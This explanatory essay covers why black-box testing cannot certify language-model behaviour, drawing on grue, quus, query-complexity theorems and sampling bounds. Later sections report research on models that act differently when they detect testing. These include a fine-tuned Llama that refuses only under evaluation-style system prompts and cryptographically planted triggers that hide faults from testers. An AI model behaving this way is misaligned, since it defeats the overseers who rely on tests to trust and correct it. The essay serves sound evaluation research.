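Goodman pointed out that how simple a rule seems can depend on the words used to define it, so a tester can't easily justify choosing addition over quus, or green over grue, on the grounds that it is simpler. Let "bleen" apply to things examined before t if they are blue, and to other things if they are green. Then, as the University of Notre Dame sets out, a thing is green if it is grue and examined before t, or bleen and not examined before t. To someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", green would seem the odd predicate because its definition would mention a time.

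Norton (2006), in *How the formal equivalence of grue and green defeats what is new*, argues that this symmetry rarely matters in practice. Outside specially constructed cases, other facts distinguish the ordinary description from the grue-like one, and an account of induction can use them. For example, an emerald's colour depends on its chemistry, and nothing known about that chemistry involves when somebody first looks at the stone. Goodman relied instead on entrenchment, roughly how often people have used a predicate in past predictions. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, takes up that solution for Kripke's problem.

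Norton's reply seems the more useful one for testers because it directs them to the facts that could break the symmetry, which for a language model are facts about how it was made. Many functions fit the same training data, but a network's design and training method make it more likely to learn some of them than others, a tendency called its inductive bias. If a tester had good evidence that training almost never produces quus-like functions for questions about returns, 1,000 correct answers would be much stronger evidence about how the model would answer the questions not asked.

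A function that looks simple to a person may not be one that training favours. Examples of short sums can't distinguish addition from a function that fails only on long sums, so which one a model learns depends on its training's bias towards some functions over others. Barman and colleagues object that adding a bias, or showing that transformers can in principle carry out any computable procedure, does not show that a model can learn new rules in general. That is a fair point about learning, but a tester can still use evidence about the biases a particular model has.

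An appeal to simplicity would not persuade Kripke's sceptic, who denies that there is any fact about what a person meant. Simplicity can help someone choose between two hypotheses about what the person meant only if there is such a fact.

### Learning in the limit

Another reply comes from the theory of learning in the limit, in which a learner sees more and more examples and may revise its guess. The learner succeeds if its guess eventually becomes right and stays right, even if it never knows when this has happened. For a claim about all cases, it needs at most one revision, because it can start by guessing that the claim is true and switch to "false" if a counterexample turns up.

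The shop's privacy officer could apply this method to the claim "no message makes the model reveal another customer's address", guessing "true" until a reply disproves it. If the claim is true, the officer is right from the start, and if it is false, a long enough search will correct the mistake. But after ten million harmless replies the guess is still "true", and the next reply may overturn it. The guarantee that the guess will eventually be right gives the officer no reason to be confident in it on any particular day.

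Barman and colleagues raise a different objection, about rules. Learning in the limit assumes that the words in the claim keep the same meaning as the examples accumulate. Kripke's sceptic disputes this assumption, so the theory cannot be used to answer the sceptic.

### Communal practice

Kripke's solution gives up the search for a fact about the individual that settles which rule they follow. People in a community correct one another, and an answer of 125 is right because others do not correct it. Wright (1984) accepts that shared practice can support a limited notion of correct use. But in his view, a community can no more restore objective meaning than a person with a private language can. One reason to agree with him is that the community, too, has worked out only finitely many sums.

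Barman and colleagues point out that in this practice other people keep correcting a speaker, whereas a model under test is only scored against a benchmark, which is a fixed record of judgements about a fixed set of cases. They add that the practice can determine which answer counts as correct without revealing what ability produced it.

That division fits the shop quite well. When an unusual return comes up, the staff can agree on the right deadline and give it to whoever scores the test. The agreed deadline determines whether a reply is an error, but the staff can't use it to predict what the model will say to the next customer. If they retrain the model to correct an error, the earlier test results describe a model they no longer use.

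### A hidden number

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) proved a result that closely resembles the quus problem. They asked whether a system could work out what expressions mean from text alone. In their model, the system may use "assertion queries" to find out whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, much as a programmer writes a check that x equals 3.

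If every expression has the same value wherever it can occur, a system can assign each expression a meaning with a finite number of queries. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, using queries to compare each one with the expression, and stops at the first with the same value. That string's position in the list serves as the expression's meaning. The search always ends because the expression itself is on the list, and two expressions get the same position exactly when they have the same value.

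This method fails when programs contain variables. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of small programs, each of which tests whether a number n is less than M. The number n is visible and varies between programs. M is hidden and the same in every program, and it may be infinite. The system has to determine, for every n, whether the test is true.

Suppose M is infinite, so the test is always true. The system queries finitely many values of n, the largest being 56, and gets "true" each time. If M were 57, it would have made the same queries and got the same answers, but the test would be false for every n from 57 upwards. Whatever finite set of values the system queries, any finite M above the largest would give the same answers, so no such set can rule out every finite M.

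A bound on n changes this. Because the test switches from true to false at a single point, a system that only has to handle values of n up to about a million can ask about the middle value, discard half the range and repeat. Merrill and colleagues note that the number of queries then grows only with the logarithm of the range, which comes to about 20 here. They also mention a variant in which M is a list of numbers and the program tests whether n is on the list. Knowing whether one number is on the list doesn't reveal whether another is, so the system would need a separate query for each of the million.

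The difference between 20 queries and a million comes entirely from what the system may assume about how the answers relate to one another. The theorem is narrower than the paper's title. It requires perfect results in every context, so a system that is wrong only for enormous values of n counts as a failure. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, although they expect those to be harder.

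### An experiment with a constructed language

Cordella and Cappelli turned Quine's story into an experiment in which they knew the right translations (*Intercepting the Kangaroo*, August 2026). Their world has 32 scenes, which vary in shape, colour, motion and the number of objects. The informant speaks an invented language of six words. Four combine colour with motion (one means "red and fast"), and the other two mean "odd" and "even". The language has no words for shape.

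A scripted learner shows the informant scenes and sees which words the informant gives in reply. For each word, it starts with 32 possible meanings, each made up of one or two features, and crosses out those that conflict with the answers. Before accepting a meaning, it predicts whether the informant will use the word for a new scene and then checks. In the "active" version, it picks the scenes on which the remaining meanings differ most. It can also give a word a second round of checks if the first ends without a decision.

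With randomly chosen checks and no second round, the learner accepted at least one wrong meaning in 12 of 50 runs and got an average of 4.18 of the six words right. With active checks and a second round, it accepted no wrong meanings in 50 runs, got an average of 4.72 words right, and left the rest undecided. Cordella and Cappelli calculate from the zero errors in 300 attempts (six words in each of 50 runs) that the error rate is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

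The researchers then made the word for "red and fast" ambiguous by showing some learners only the 24 of 32 scenes in which "red triangle" would fit the word equally well.

| Learner | Correct | Wrong | Reported a tie | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive elimination, only the 24 scenes | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Full method, free to construct other scenes | 28 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| Full method, only the 24 scenes | 0 | 0 | 9 | 41 |

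The passive learner failed 50 times out of 50 partly because its fixed tie-breaking rule happened to pick the wrong meaning every time. The last row is more informative. After the eight scenes that could separate the two meanings were removed, the full method never found the right answer, but it also never reported that it had.

For most of the counts, the informant was a script that applied the vocabulary perfectly. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, at temperature zero, was the informant for only 10 runs and 584 calls, and gave the same results as the script. Cordella and Cappelli also added noise to the scripted informant, so that each word had a 2 per cent chance of wrongly appearing or disappearing. The learner still accepted no wrong meanings, but its average fell to 3.54 correct words. At 10 per cent, it averaged 1.16 correct words and accepted five wrong meanings in 50 runs.

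The world is also so small that a tester could have shown the informant all 32 scenes in fewer exchanges than the 60 or so the full method used per run. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how well such methods would work on a realistic prompt space. Its competing meanings differ in at least some scenes, as green and grue do, whereas "rabbit" and "rabbit stage" apply to exactly the same scenes. Cordella and Cappelli claim to capture only the part of Quine's thesis that concerns which scenes a word applies to.

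A last experiment used two words whose meanings were not on the learner's list. One meant "more objects than in the previous scene", and the other applied to triangles in odd numbers and to circles in even numbers. The learner left both undecided in all 30 runs. Cordella and Cappelli then let a language model suggest further meanings, and the script tested each one before accepting it. The learner found the right meaning in 11 of 60 attempts when Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 made the suggestions, and in 43 of 60 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. When Cordella and Cappelli added the missing kinds of meaning to the list by hand, the learner succeeded in all 60.

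## How many queries a worst-case claim needs

One bad reply would refute the privacy officer's claim that no customer message will make the model reveal another customer's address, but it is harder to determine how many good replies would establish the claim. To keep the counting simple, we can assume that the model always gives the same reply to the same message, as it does under greedy decoding with repeatable arithmetic.

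### With no assumptions about the model

Suppose customers could send N different messages, and a tester tries T of them and gets only harmless replies. A second model could give the same replies to those T messages but reveal an address in reply to one of the others. A tester with a fixed procedure would get the same record from both models and so reach the same verdict. This is true even if the tester chooses each message based on earlier replies, because identical replies lead to identical choices. Only a tester who has tried all N messages can rule out such a model.

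Picking messages at random helps a little if the officer accepts a wrong verdict up to one time in three. Suppose the fault affects a single message, equally likely to be any of the N. With T queries, the tester finds it with probability T/N. Otherwise the tester has to guess, and can guess "faulty" at most a third of the time without wrongly failing too many faultless models. The chance of catching the faulty model is therefore at most 1/3 + (2/3)(T/N), which reaches two thirds only when T is half of N. For the 10⁴⁰ possible questions about returns, that means 5 × 10³⁹ queries.

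*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) says that a tester can establish that a model never leaks a secret within a stated set of prompts either by evaluating every prompt in the set or by finding a sound structural argument. The model's size seems a promising start for such an argument. A model with a limited number of weights can't store an arbitrary list of exceptions, so it can't produce most of the conceivable patterns of answers. The remaining patterns may be few enough for a tester to tell apart.

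### A small circuit with a hidden fault

Wu and colleagues prove that limiting the size is not enough. Their theorem concerns Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates (AND, OR and NOT). Each circuit takes an input of n bits and outputs 1 if the model fails on that input and 0 if it passes. The tester can query any inputs and has to estimate how many of the 2ⁿ inputs fail, to within M. Suppose that

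T(2M + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ⁻².

Then no tester who makes at most T queries can succeed with probability at least 2/3 on every circuit of size s, as long as s is at least some constant times n.

The proof treats each input as a binary number, so the inputs run from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. A coin toss determines the model. If the coin lands heads, the model never fails, and if it lands tails, the model fails only on a block of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs at a random position. The number of failures is therefore 0 or 2M + 1, and no estimate is within M of both.

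Take any tester with a fixed procedure. As long as every query passes, the procedure makes the same queries whichever model it is testing. The chance that at least one of these T queries lands in the block is at most T(2M + 1)/2ⁿ, which the condition limits to a quarter. So with probability at least 3/4, the tester would see nothing but passes whichever way the coin fell. Whatever estimate the tester then gives is wrong for heads or for tails, and the two are equally likely. The overall chance of failure is at least 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, which is more than the permitted 1/3. (Strictly, the block has only 2ⁿ − 2M possible starting points, so the quarter should be slightly larger. It stays below a third, and the tester still fails more than a third of the time.)

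A tester who randomises is in effect choosing a fixed procedure at random. Each fixed procedure fails at least 3/8 of the time, averaged over the coin and the block's position, so the randomised tester does too. The tester must therefore fail at least that often on some particular model. This step is known as Yao's principle.

The failing inputs form a block so that a small circuit can contain such a fault, since an arbitrary set of inputs might need a huge circuit. To recognise a block that starts at a, the circuit only has to check that x is at least a and at most a + 2M. Comparing x with a fixed number takes a gate or two per bit, so about 200 gates are enough for 60-bit inputs.

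Suppose the shop identifies orders by 18-digit numbers, which fit in 60 bits, and the model mishandles one block of about a million consecutive order numbers. With n = 60 and M = 500,000, the theorem rules out any tester who makes at most 2⁵⁸ / 1,000,001 queries, about 2.9 × 10¹¹. That many queries would take about nine years at a thousand a second.

| Tolerance M | Hidden block as a share of all inputs | Queries that are not enough |
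|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ |
| 500,000 | 1 in 1.2 × 10¹² | 2.9 × 10¹¹ |
| 5 × 10¹¹ | 1 in 1.2 million | 290,000 |
| 5 × 10¹⁴ | 1 in 1,200 | 290 |

The theorem requires many queries only when the blocks are small. If the tester can tolerate a failure rate of one in a thousand, it rules out only tests of a few hundred queries, which take little effort to run. This is consistent with the paper's results on average performance.

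### Adaptive queries and longer tests

Adaptive testing works when earlier answers help the tester choose where to look next, as with Merrill and colleagues' hidden threshold, where each answer halved the remaining range. But a pass on one order number rules out only the blocks that contain it, about a million positions out of 10¹⁸. Until something fails, the tester has no reason to look in one unexplored region rather than another. After the first failure, adaptive testing would find the edge of the block in about 20 more queries.

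A model with a short description can still take a huge number of queries to test. It takes only 60 bits to specify where the block starts, so 60 yes-or-no answers could identify it if each one halved the list of candidates, but no query does that here. The tester in the example could make a billion times more queries than the circuit has gates and still be unable to tell a faultless model from one with a million failures.

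Even knowing how the failures are arranged helps little. A tester who knew that any failures formed a block of exactly 1,000,001 consecutive inputs could query every 1,000,001st input and be certain of finding the block if it existed. That would take about 1.2 × 10¹² queries, only four times the number that the theorem rules out.

### Parity functions

Wu and colleagues point out that some families of models are easy to check. A parity function outputs 1 if an odd number of the bits in a fixed subset of its input are 1. There are 2⁶⁰ parity functions on 60 bits, about as many as there are positions for the hidden block, yet 20 random queries are nearly always enough to check whether a given one is correct.

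Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. At least one bit affects the output of one function but not the other. Flipping that bit turns agreement into disagreement and vice versa, so the inputs form pairs with one agreement and one disagreement in each. A wrong parity function therefore has an even chance of giving the right output on a random query, and about a one in a million chance of doing so on 20 of them.

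More generally, if every wrong candidate disagrees with the correct function on at least a share d of all inputs, ln(1/δ)/d random queries are enough to expose a wrong candidate with probability at least 1 − δ. For the block of a million order numbers, d is about 9 × 10⁻¹³, so 95 per cent confidence takes about 3.5 × 10¹² queries. An assumption about a model is therefore useful if it implies that the model is either right on every input or wrong on a large share of them.

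The tester needs an independent reason to believe the assumption, because a model that computes the correct parity function everywhere except on the hidden block would almost certainly pass the 20 queries too.

### Machines with a limited number of states

A finite-state machine reads one symbol at a time, and its current state and that symbol determine its output and its next state. Tsun Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, gives the example of a program that prints only the comments in a text, the parts between /* and */. Its design has four states, which track whether the program is inside a comment and whether it has just read a character that might begin or end one. A few short texts can show whether the program is correct on all of the infinitely many possible texts, if the tester can put an upper limit on how many states the program has in advance.

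Without that limit, the indistinguishable-model argument applies again. The mathematician Edward Moore proved in 1956 that for any machine and any experiment on it, there are other machines that behave differently but would have given the same results in that experiment. If the longest test is 1,000 symbols, one of them might behave normally for all 1,000 and go wrong on the next, but it needs about 1,000 states to count that far. If two machines with at most m states each behave differently, they differ on some sequence of at most 2m − 1 symbols. If a machine has at most four states and reads three kinds of symbol (a slash, a star and anything else), a tester can identify its behaviour completely by trying all 3⁷ = 2,187 sequences of seven symbols, provided the tester can restart it before each sequence.

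Chow's method needs far fewer because the tester already has a design with a known number of states, n, and wants to know whether it matches the correct version. The tester first estimates m, the largest number of states the correct version could have. Each test sequence has two parts. Together, the first parts take the design through every transition from every state. The second parts tell any two of its states apart, which reveals where each transition led. If m is greater than n, the tester also inserts every run of up to m − n symbols between the two parts. Chow proves that the two machines behave identically on all inputs if and only if they agree on these test sequences. The comment printer, with m = n = 4, needs at most 26 sequences, none longer than five characters.

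The closing part matters because a transition can produce the right output and still lead to the wrong state. Chow worked through three real designs by hand. One was a five-state, four-input module of a process control system, for which the method gave 48 sequences. Those sequences revealed an error that a test could miss even if it used every transition.

All of this depends on the estimate of m, which Chow leaves to human judgement. In his three cases he assumed that the correct version had no more states than the design. Allowing for 10 extra states in the comment printer raises the number of sequences from 26 to about 2.3 million, and allowing for 20 raises it to more than 10¹¹. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, say that this exponential growth makes such tests practical only for a few extra states. They study a different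 assumption about the possible faults, which allows for many more states. Two standard testing methods already give complete tests under it, but three others don't always.

A language model running on a real computer has finite memory, so it has finitely many states. Peleska (2008) notes that this is true of computer systems in general, but that the hardware allows far too many states for this kind of testing to be feasible. A language model could have as many states as there are possible texts, since its next reply may depend on any detail of the text so far. The shop might design its chat around a dozen stages, such as asking for the order number and checking the delivery date. Chow's method would work if the model's behaviour depended only on the current stage, but it may also depend on anything else in the conversation.

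### From circuits to trained transformers

Wu and colleagues prove their theorem only for Boolean circuits, but they expect something similar to hold for neural networks, including transformers. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) partly support this expectation in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*. They study the smallest set of labelled examples that would certify that a learned function equals the intended one, which in effect gives the tester the best possible list of tests. They show that for threshold circuits, whose gates resemble simple artificial neurons, one gate more than the task requires can make this list exponentially long in the size of the input. A single such gate can respond to exactly one input pattern, so a hidden error can need very little spare capacity.

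They prove an analogous result for transformers that do their arithmetic with limited precision and are only slightly larger than necessary. The list must still be exponentially long even if the number of mistakes allowed grows polynomially with the input size. Allowing a fixed percentage of mistakes permits a great many. On 60-bit inputs, for example, a 1 per cent limit allows about 10¹⁶ mistakes.

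So transformers can plausibly contain faults that black-box tests would miss. The order-number fault could be simple. If a particular string of 12 digits made the model fail, it would fail on all of the million consecutive 18-digit numbers that begin with that string.

None of these proofs shows whether training produces such faults. In Wu and colleagues' proof, a coin flip determines whether the model has a fault, and nobody trains language models that way. Their theorem rules out a guarantee for every circuit of a given size, but it doesn't make a hidden fault likely in the shop's model.

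But the tests add little to the tester's confidence. Suppose that before testing, the tester puts the chance of a hidden block of a million failures at 1 per cent, with every position equally likely. After the model passes 2.9 × 10¹¹ tests, the chance is still about 0.75 per cent. If 1 per cent was too high to begin with, the reasons for lowering it have to come mostly from other evidence, such as what training tends to produce.

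Some faults are also less random than the proof assumes. Someone who tampers with the training data may tie bad behaviour to a trigger that testers are unlikely to try. An input that is rare in testing may also be common in use. The million order numbers are a negligible share of all 18-digit numbers, but they could be the ones the shop issues next year. Srivastava (2026) shows in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* that, for models with a hidden condition of this kind, no black-box tester can reliably estimate the risk in deployment if the expected number of test prompts that trigger the condition is below a fixed bound.

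A tester with a full description of the model can do more than count passes, but the computation may still be hard. *Checking Leakage Witnesses* studies how hard it is to decide from such a description whether the probability of a leak stays below a given bound for every prompt in a stated set. The difficulty depends partly on how the model generates its reply. For some models, the tester can read the probability of a leak on one prompt directly from the final table of token probabilities, while for others the tester has to add up probabilities over all the earlier random choices.

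## What random sampling certifies, and for which prompts

Suppose a model mishandles one block of a million order numbers out of 10¹⁸. No feasible worst-case test would reliably find that block, but it would still be true that the model fails on fewer than one in a thousand order numbers, with every number weighted equally. Random sampling can support claims like this without any assumption about how the model works.

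### The rule of three

Suppose the tester draws n prompts independently from some distribution and takes one reply to each. Let p be the average failure rate, the mean of q(x) over that distribution. Each query then shows a failure with probability p, whatever the model is like inside. Because the draws are independent, the chance of seeing no failures at all is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a fault occurs on 1 per cent of prompts, a random sample of 100 prompts will miss it about 37 per cent of the time.

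The tester can also use a clean record to put an upper bound on the failure rate. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05, and approximating ln(1 − p) as −p for small p, gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. By this approximation, known as the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in n independent trials can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. For 3,000 clean replies the bound is 0.1 per cent. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* starts from the rate instead and calculates that a tester needs 2,996 prompts for a 95 per cent chance of encountering a condition that holds for one prompt in a thousand, and 4,606 for a 99 per cent chance.

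The 95 per cent describes the testing procedure. If the true rate is 0.1 per cent or higher, at most one such test in twenty will find no instances of the behaviour. This does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the rate is below 0.1 per cent. That probability would also depend on how plausible low rates were before the test.

A failure rate of 0.1 per cent still means a million failures in a billion uses. The shop would need about three million sampled conversations, none ending with an undeserved refund, to show by this method that the rate is below one in a million. With fewer conversations, it would have to extrapolate to rates lower than its sample can establish, which requires further assumptions.

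The formula doesn't include the size of the prompt space, so 3,000 draws support the same bound whether customers could ask ten thousand questions or 10⁴⁰. Whether the draws are independent matters much more. If the tester makes 3,000 prompts by putting 100 product names into each of 30 templates, and the model's mistakes depend mainly on the template, the test gives little more information than 30 independent draws.

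When some replies do fail, the tester can estimate the rate. Hoeffding's inequality says that the average of n scores between 0 and 1 differs from the true mean by more than t with probability at most 2exp(−2nt²), so 738 prompts are enough to get within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. In a more refined version, which Talwar quotes, the number of prompts needed is proportional to the smaller of the rate and one minus the rate. The shop needs about 4,500 prompts to measure a rate near 3 per cent to within half a percentage point, and would need about 38,000 for a rate near 50 per cent.

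The shop can also score the same 3,000 replies for twenty faults. But if it uses the rule of three for each one, the chance that at least one bound is wrong may be well above 5 per cent. Allowing each bound a 0.25 per cent chance of error keeps the chance of any error at or below 5 per cent, and raises each bound from 3/n to 6/n, or 0.2 per cent. The bound grows only logarithmically with the number of faults.

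### One sample for a thousand retailers

A failure rate measured for one group of customers may be wrong for another. Suppose 1,000 retailers use the same model, each with its own mix of questions. They want every retailer's failure rate estimated to within 5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent chance that all 1,000 estimates are that close. If each retailer is tested separately, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size of about 2,120 prompts per retailer, or 2.1 million in total.

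Wu and colleagues prove that in the worst case the tester can't do much better. In such a case, each retailer's customers might all ask one question that no other retailer's customers ask, and the model might get each question wrong slightly more or slightly less than half the time. The answers to one question carry no information about the others, so the number of queries has to grow in proportion to the number of retailers. This holds even if the tester only wants the highest failure rate, because any retailer could have it.

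Most furniture retailers get many of the same questions, however, and one shared sample can then serve them all. The method is importance weighting. Let dᵢ(x) be the probability of prompt x at retailer i, and let s(x) be its probability in the shared sample. To estimate retailer i's rate, the tester multiplies the score of each reply by the weight dᵢ(x)/s(x) and takes the average. If returns questions are twice as common at that retailer as in the shared sample, each one counts double. The estimate is right on average because s(x) cancels:

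Σ s(x) · [dᵢ(x)/s(x)] · q(x) = Σ dᵢ(x) · q(x).

The right-hand side is the retailer's failure rate. This works only if every prompt that the retailer's customers might send has some chance of being drawn for the shared sample. If that chance is very small, the weight is very large, and a few replies can change the estimate substantially.

A quantity called the χ² divergence measures how serious this problem is:

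χ²(dᵢ‖s) = Σ s(x) · (dᵢ(x)/s(x) − 1)².

The χ²-divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same, and adding 1 to it gives the average squared weight. The χ²-radius V is the smallest that a tester can make the largest divergence among the retailers by choosing the shared distribution s.

Wu and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, (1 + V) · log(m/δ)/ε² queries are enough to estimate the rates in all m settings to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Testing each setting separately takes about m · log(m/δ)/ε² queries, so the shared sample needs about (1 + V)/m as many, ignoring constants. For 1,000 retailers with V = 3, that is 1/250 as many.

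Suppose, for example, that each retailer's customers ask 100 of 400 types of question equally often, and the tester draws evenly from all 400. For any one retailer, the weight is 4 on about a quarter of the sample and 0 on the rest, so the divergence V is ¼ × 3² + ¾ × 1² = 3. Only that quarter is relevant to the retailer, so a shared sample of roughly 8,500 queries would give each retailer its 2,120.

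Weights are rarely this regular, and the constants can then cancel much of the saving. To keep a few huge weights from distorting the estimate, Wu and colleagues split the sample into blocks, average the weighted scores within each block and take the median of those averages. With the block size in their proof, 8(1 + V)/ε², each block has 12,800 queries. A standard calculation gives 24 blocks for the confidence required here, or about 307,000 queries, which is a seventh of what separate tests need rather than 1/250.

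The logarithm of m cannot be removed, because Wu and colleagues construct families of settings in which no tester can avoid it, even though V is at most 1. They also show that a broad class of testing methods cannot avoid the dependence on V, provided no weight is too large. Without that condition, the divergence can overstate the difficulty of testing. If half a per cent of a retailer's prompts concern a topic that almost never appears in the shared sample, the retailer's divergence can exceed 50. But those prompts can change its failure rate by at most half a percentage point, so the tester might do better to leave them out and accept the error.

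The same approach can cover prompt distributions that nobody has listed. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of prompts. If the distance is t, the model's failure rates under the two distributions differ by at most t. A tester can therefore estimate failure rates for a finite grid of distributions and, for any other distribution, use the estimate from the nearest one in the grid. For example, Wu and colleagues consider inputs with k yes-or-no features, each present independently with the same unknown probability. One sample can cover every value of that probability, and its size grows roughly with the square root of k.

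All of this requires the tester to know the weights, and Wu and colleagues assume full knowledge of the settings. A retailer can count how often customers ask about warranties but can't tell how probable one exact message is. In practice, the tester would have to weight by type of question, which assumes that warranty questions are about as hard for the model at one retailer as at another.

### Test questions the model may have seen

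The formula (1 − p)ⁿ also assumes that the choice of prompts did not influence the model. This assumption fails if the developer trained the model on the test questions. Talwar proved that a test can still work in that case if a small number of questions covers most of the distribution.

A model that answers every question correctly and one that answers only the test questions correctly get the same test results, but their error rates differ by the total probability of the questions outside the test. The tester's estimate must therefore be off by at least half that difference for one of them. If the 1,000 most common questions make up 60 per cent of what customers ask, any test of 1,000 questions leaves out at least 40 per cent, so the estimate can be off by at least 20 percentage points.

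Talwar calls a distribution amenable if, for each number t, some set of at most t questions covers all but at most a share aₜ of the probability, and aₜ approaches zero as t grows. Every distribution over a finite prompt space is amenable, so the important property is how fast aₜ falls. If the frequency of the i-th most common question is proportional to 1/i², the 100 most common questions cover at least 99 per cent of the total. Talwar argues that when a distribution is this concentrated, contamination is not a reason to drop a question. His example is a transit agency's chatbot, which must be able to say what a monthly pass costs. Its answer matters even if the question appeared many times in the training data.

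He offers some evidence that real distributions are concentrated. In a large collection of Reddit posts, 1,000 words account for nearly three quarters of all word use, and 10,000 words for nearly 93 per cent. According to a study he cites, more than 30 per cent of ChatGPT prompts fall into one of 66 tasks. The task figure is less useful to a tester than it seems, because people can phrase the same task in countless ways, and a model may have memorised only some of them. A tester who counts each task as one question must assume that the model treats all wordings of that task alike.

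If the sampled questions may have shaped the model, Talwar's theorem requires about 755,000 draws to guarantee an estimate within 15 percentage points with 90 per cent confidence, even when customers ask only 1,000 different yes-or-no questions. With fresh questions, 67 draws would be enough. The theorem's constants may be loose, but Talwar proves that the number of draws must grow with the number of different questions in the worst case. A model shaped by the sample could make its mistakes on the questions that came up less often in the sample than they do in real use.

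An outdated test may still be good enough for comparing models. Talwar notes that image classifiers did noticeably worse on newly collected pictures than on the old benchmarks, but their ranking stayed mostly the same.

New questions usually need someone to supply the correct answers, but a tester can do without an answer key when those answers follow a known pattern. Suppose the task is to add up the prices in a basket. The total for basket x must equal the total for x combined with a random basket r, minus the total for r. So the tester asks the model for the totals of the combined basket and of r, subtracts the second from the first, and repeats this with other random baskets. The most common result is taken as the "self-corrected" answer for x. Computer scientists developed this technique for testing programs.

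The tester then compares these self-corrected answers with the answer key for the old test questions. If the model memorised the right totals for the test baskets but follows a wrong rule elsewhere, its self-corrected answers will follow the wrong rule and disagree with the key. Finally, the tester checks how often the model's direct answers to fresh questions match its self-corrected ones. Talwar proves that this procedure gives useful estimates for some simple mathematical tasks, including the parity functions from the previous section. The proof needs an assumption about the correct answers but none about the model.

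### Prompts that were rare in testing

Suppose the furniture shop tests its model on English messages, with only one test prompt in a million in Dutch. It then opens in the Netherlands, and 30 per cent of the messages its model receives are now in Dutch. Whether a message is in Dutch is then the kind of condition Srivastava studies, and his bound sets a minimum on the tester's expected error.

The argument compares two models. They have identical output distributions for every prompt that doesn't meet the condition. For prompts that do, their outputs never overlap, so a single Dutch message would tell the tester which model it is. Let a be the share of test prompts that meet the condition and b the share of deployment prompts. Each reply has a loss between 0 and 1, and L is the difference in the faulty model's average loss between prompts that meet the condition and prompts that don't. The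 tester draws m prompts from the evaluation distribution and has no access to the deployment distribution. Srivastava proves that, for at least one of the two models, the expected error of any estimate of the average loss in deployment is at least

(bL/4) · (1 − a)ᵐ.

In the Dutch example, suppose the sound model never fails and the faulty one fails on every Dutch message and no others, so L = 1. Their failure rates in deployment are 0 and 0.3. The chance that none of 100,000 test prompts is in Dutch is about 0.905. If none is, the tester sees the same record for both models and must give both the same estimate. The distances from that estimate to 0 and to 0.3 add up to at least 0.3, so the average error across the two models is at least 0.15. Multiplying by 0.905 gives a lower bound of 0.136 on the expected error. The published formula gives half that, 0.068, because one step of the proof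 is looser than necessary. Even the lower figure means an expected error of more than 6 percentage points after 100,000 tests.

The rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.003 per cent. That bound is valid only for the distribution that the test prompts came from, so it does not cover prompts from the shop's new customers.

With three million test prompts, the tester would probably see a few Dutch messages and a few failures. If the tester only counted the failures, they would report a rate of about one in a million, which is again correct for the test prompts but useless for deployment. A tester who noticed what the failures have in common could send a few dozen more Dutch messages and find the problem at once. A tester who had thought of Dutch beforehand could have sent those messages without running the three million prompts.

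Srivastava also considers testers who can choose their prompts freely. The bound then becomes (aL/4)(1 − ma), which is less than one in a million in this example. In the proof, the condition holds at random points in the prompt space, so a tester can't guess where it holds, but customers will hardly ever run into it either. The gap can be large only if the condition is common in use and still hard for a tester to find.

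Cryptography can provide such a condition. In Srivastava's construction, each prompt contains two strings, and the model misbehaves only if a secret function turns the second string into the first. Someone who holds a secret key can make every deployment prompt meet the condition. A tester without the key would have to reverse a function designed to be practically irreversible. The trigger is one that somebody planted deliberately, and the result depends on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions and on the tester having no way to compute the secret function. Srivastava says the bounds do not imply that typical trained models have such hidden conditions.

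### Models that respond to signs of a test

A tester can add Dutch messages to a test, but adding messages that don't look like part of a test is harder. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, examines models whose behaviour depends on a signal that gives some information about whether they are being tested. He calls this evaluation awareness. The signal might be a phrase in the system prompt, a standard format, or the kind of question safety testers tend to ask.

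This can happen even if the model has no concept of a test, because it may have come to rely on a feature that test prompts share. The model may also behave well under observation to pursue some other goal later. Both cases can produce the same test record.

His argument assumes that the tester observes only a limited set of interactions, that some possible models respond to the signal, and that two possible models behave identically in every interaction the test can include but differently outside the test. The probability of any test record depends only on the tester's choices and the model's output probabilities in those interactions. Both are the same for the two models, so no statistical method can tell them apart.

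The conclusion depends almost entirely on the third assumption. It is more useful to know that extra data of the same kind doesn't help. If one prompt in a million is Dutch, a tester who keeps sampling will eventually draw one, but if every test prompt carries the signal, the tester will never see a prompt without it. In Srivastava's formula a is then zero, and the bound stays at bL/4 however many prompts the tester sends.

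Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with two simulated agents that have to cross a grid without stepping into lava. Visible guardrails always line the safe route in the test layouts, but only half the time in deployment. One agent avoids the lava with or without guardrails, while the other takes a risky shortcut when it detects too few of them.

| Agent | Failure rate in testing | Failure rate in deployment |
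|---|---|---|
| Avoids lava regardless of guardrails | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes the shortcut when guardrails are missing | 0.008% | 48.381% |

Each figure comes from 100,000 runs. The second agent failed eight times in testing, so a tester could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate was below about 0.015 per cent. That conclusion would be correct for layouts with guardrails.

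He also built a language model with this property by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on about 1,500 examples. He trained it to output a label meaning "refuse" when the system prompt described the model as under evaluation, and a label meaning "comply" when the system prompt described it as in deployment. The model produced the intended label every time when tested on new user prompts with the system prompts worded as in training.

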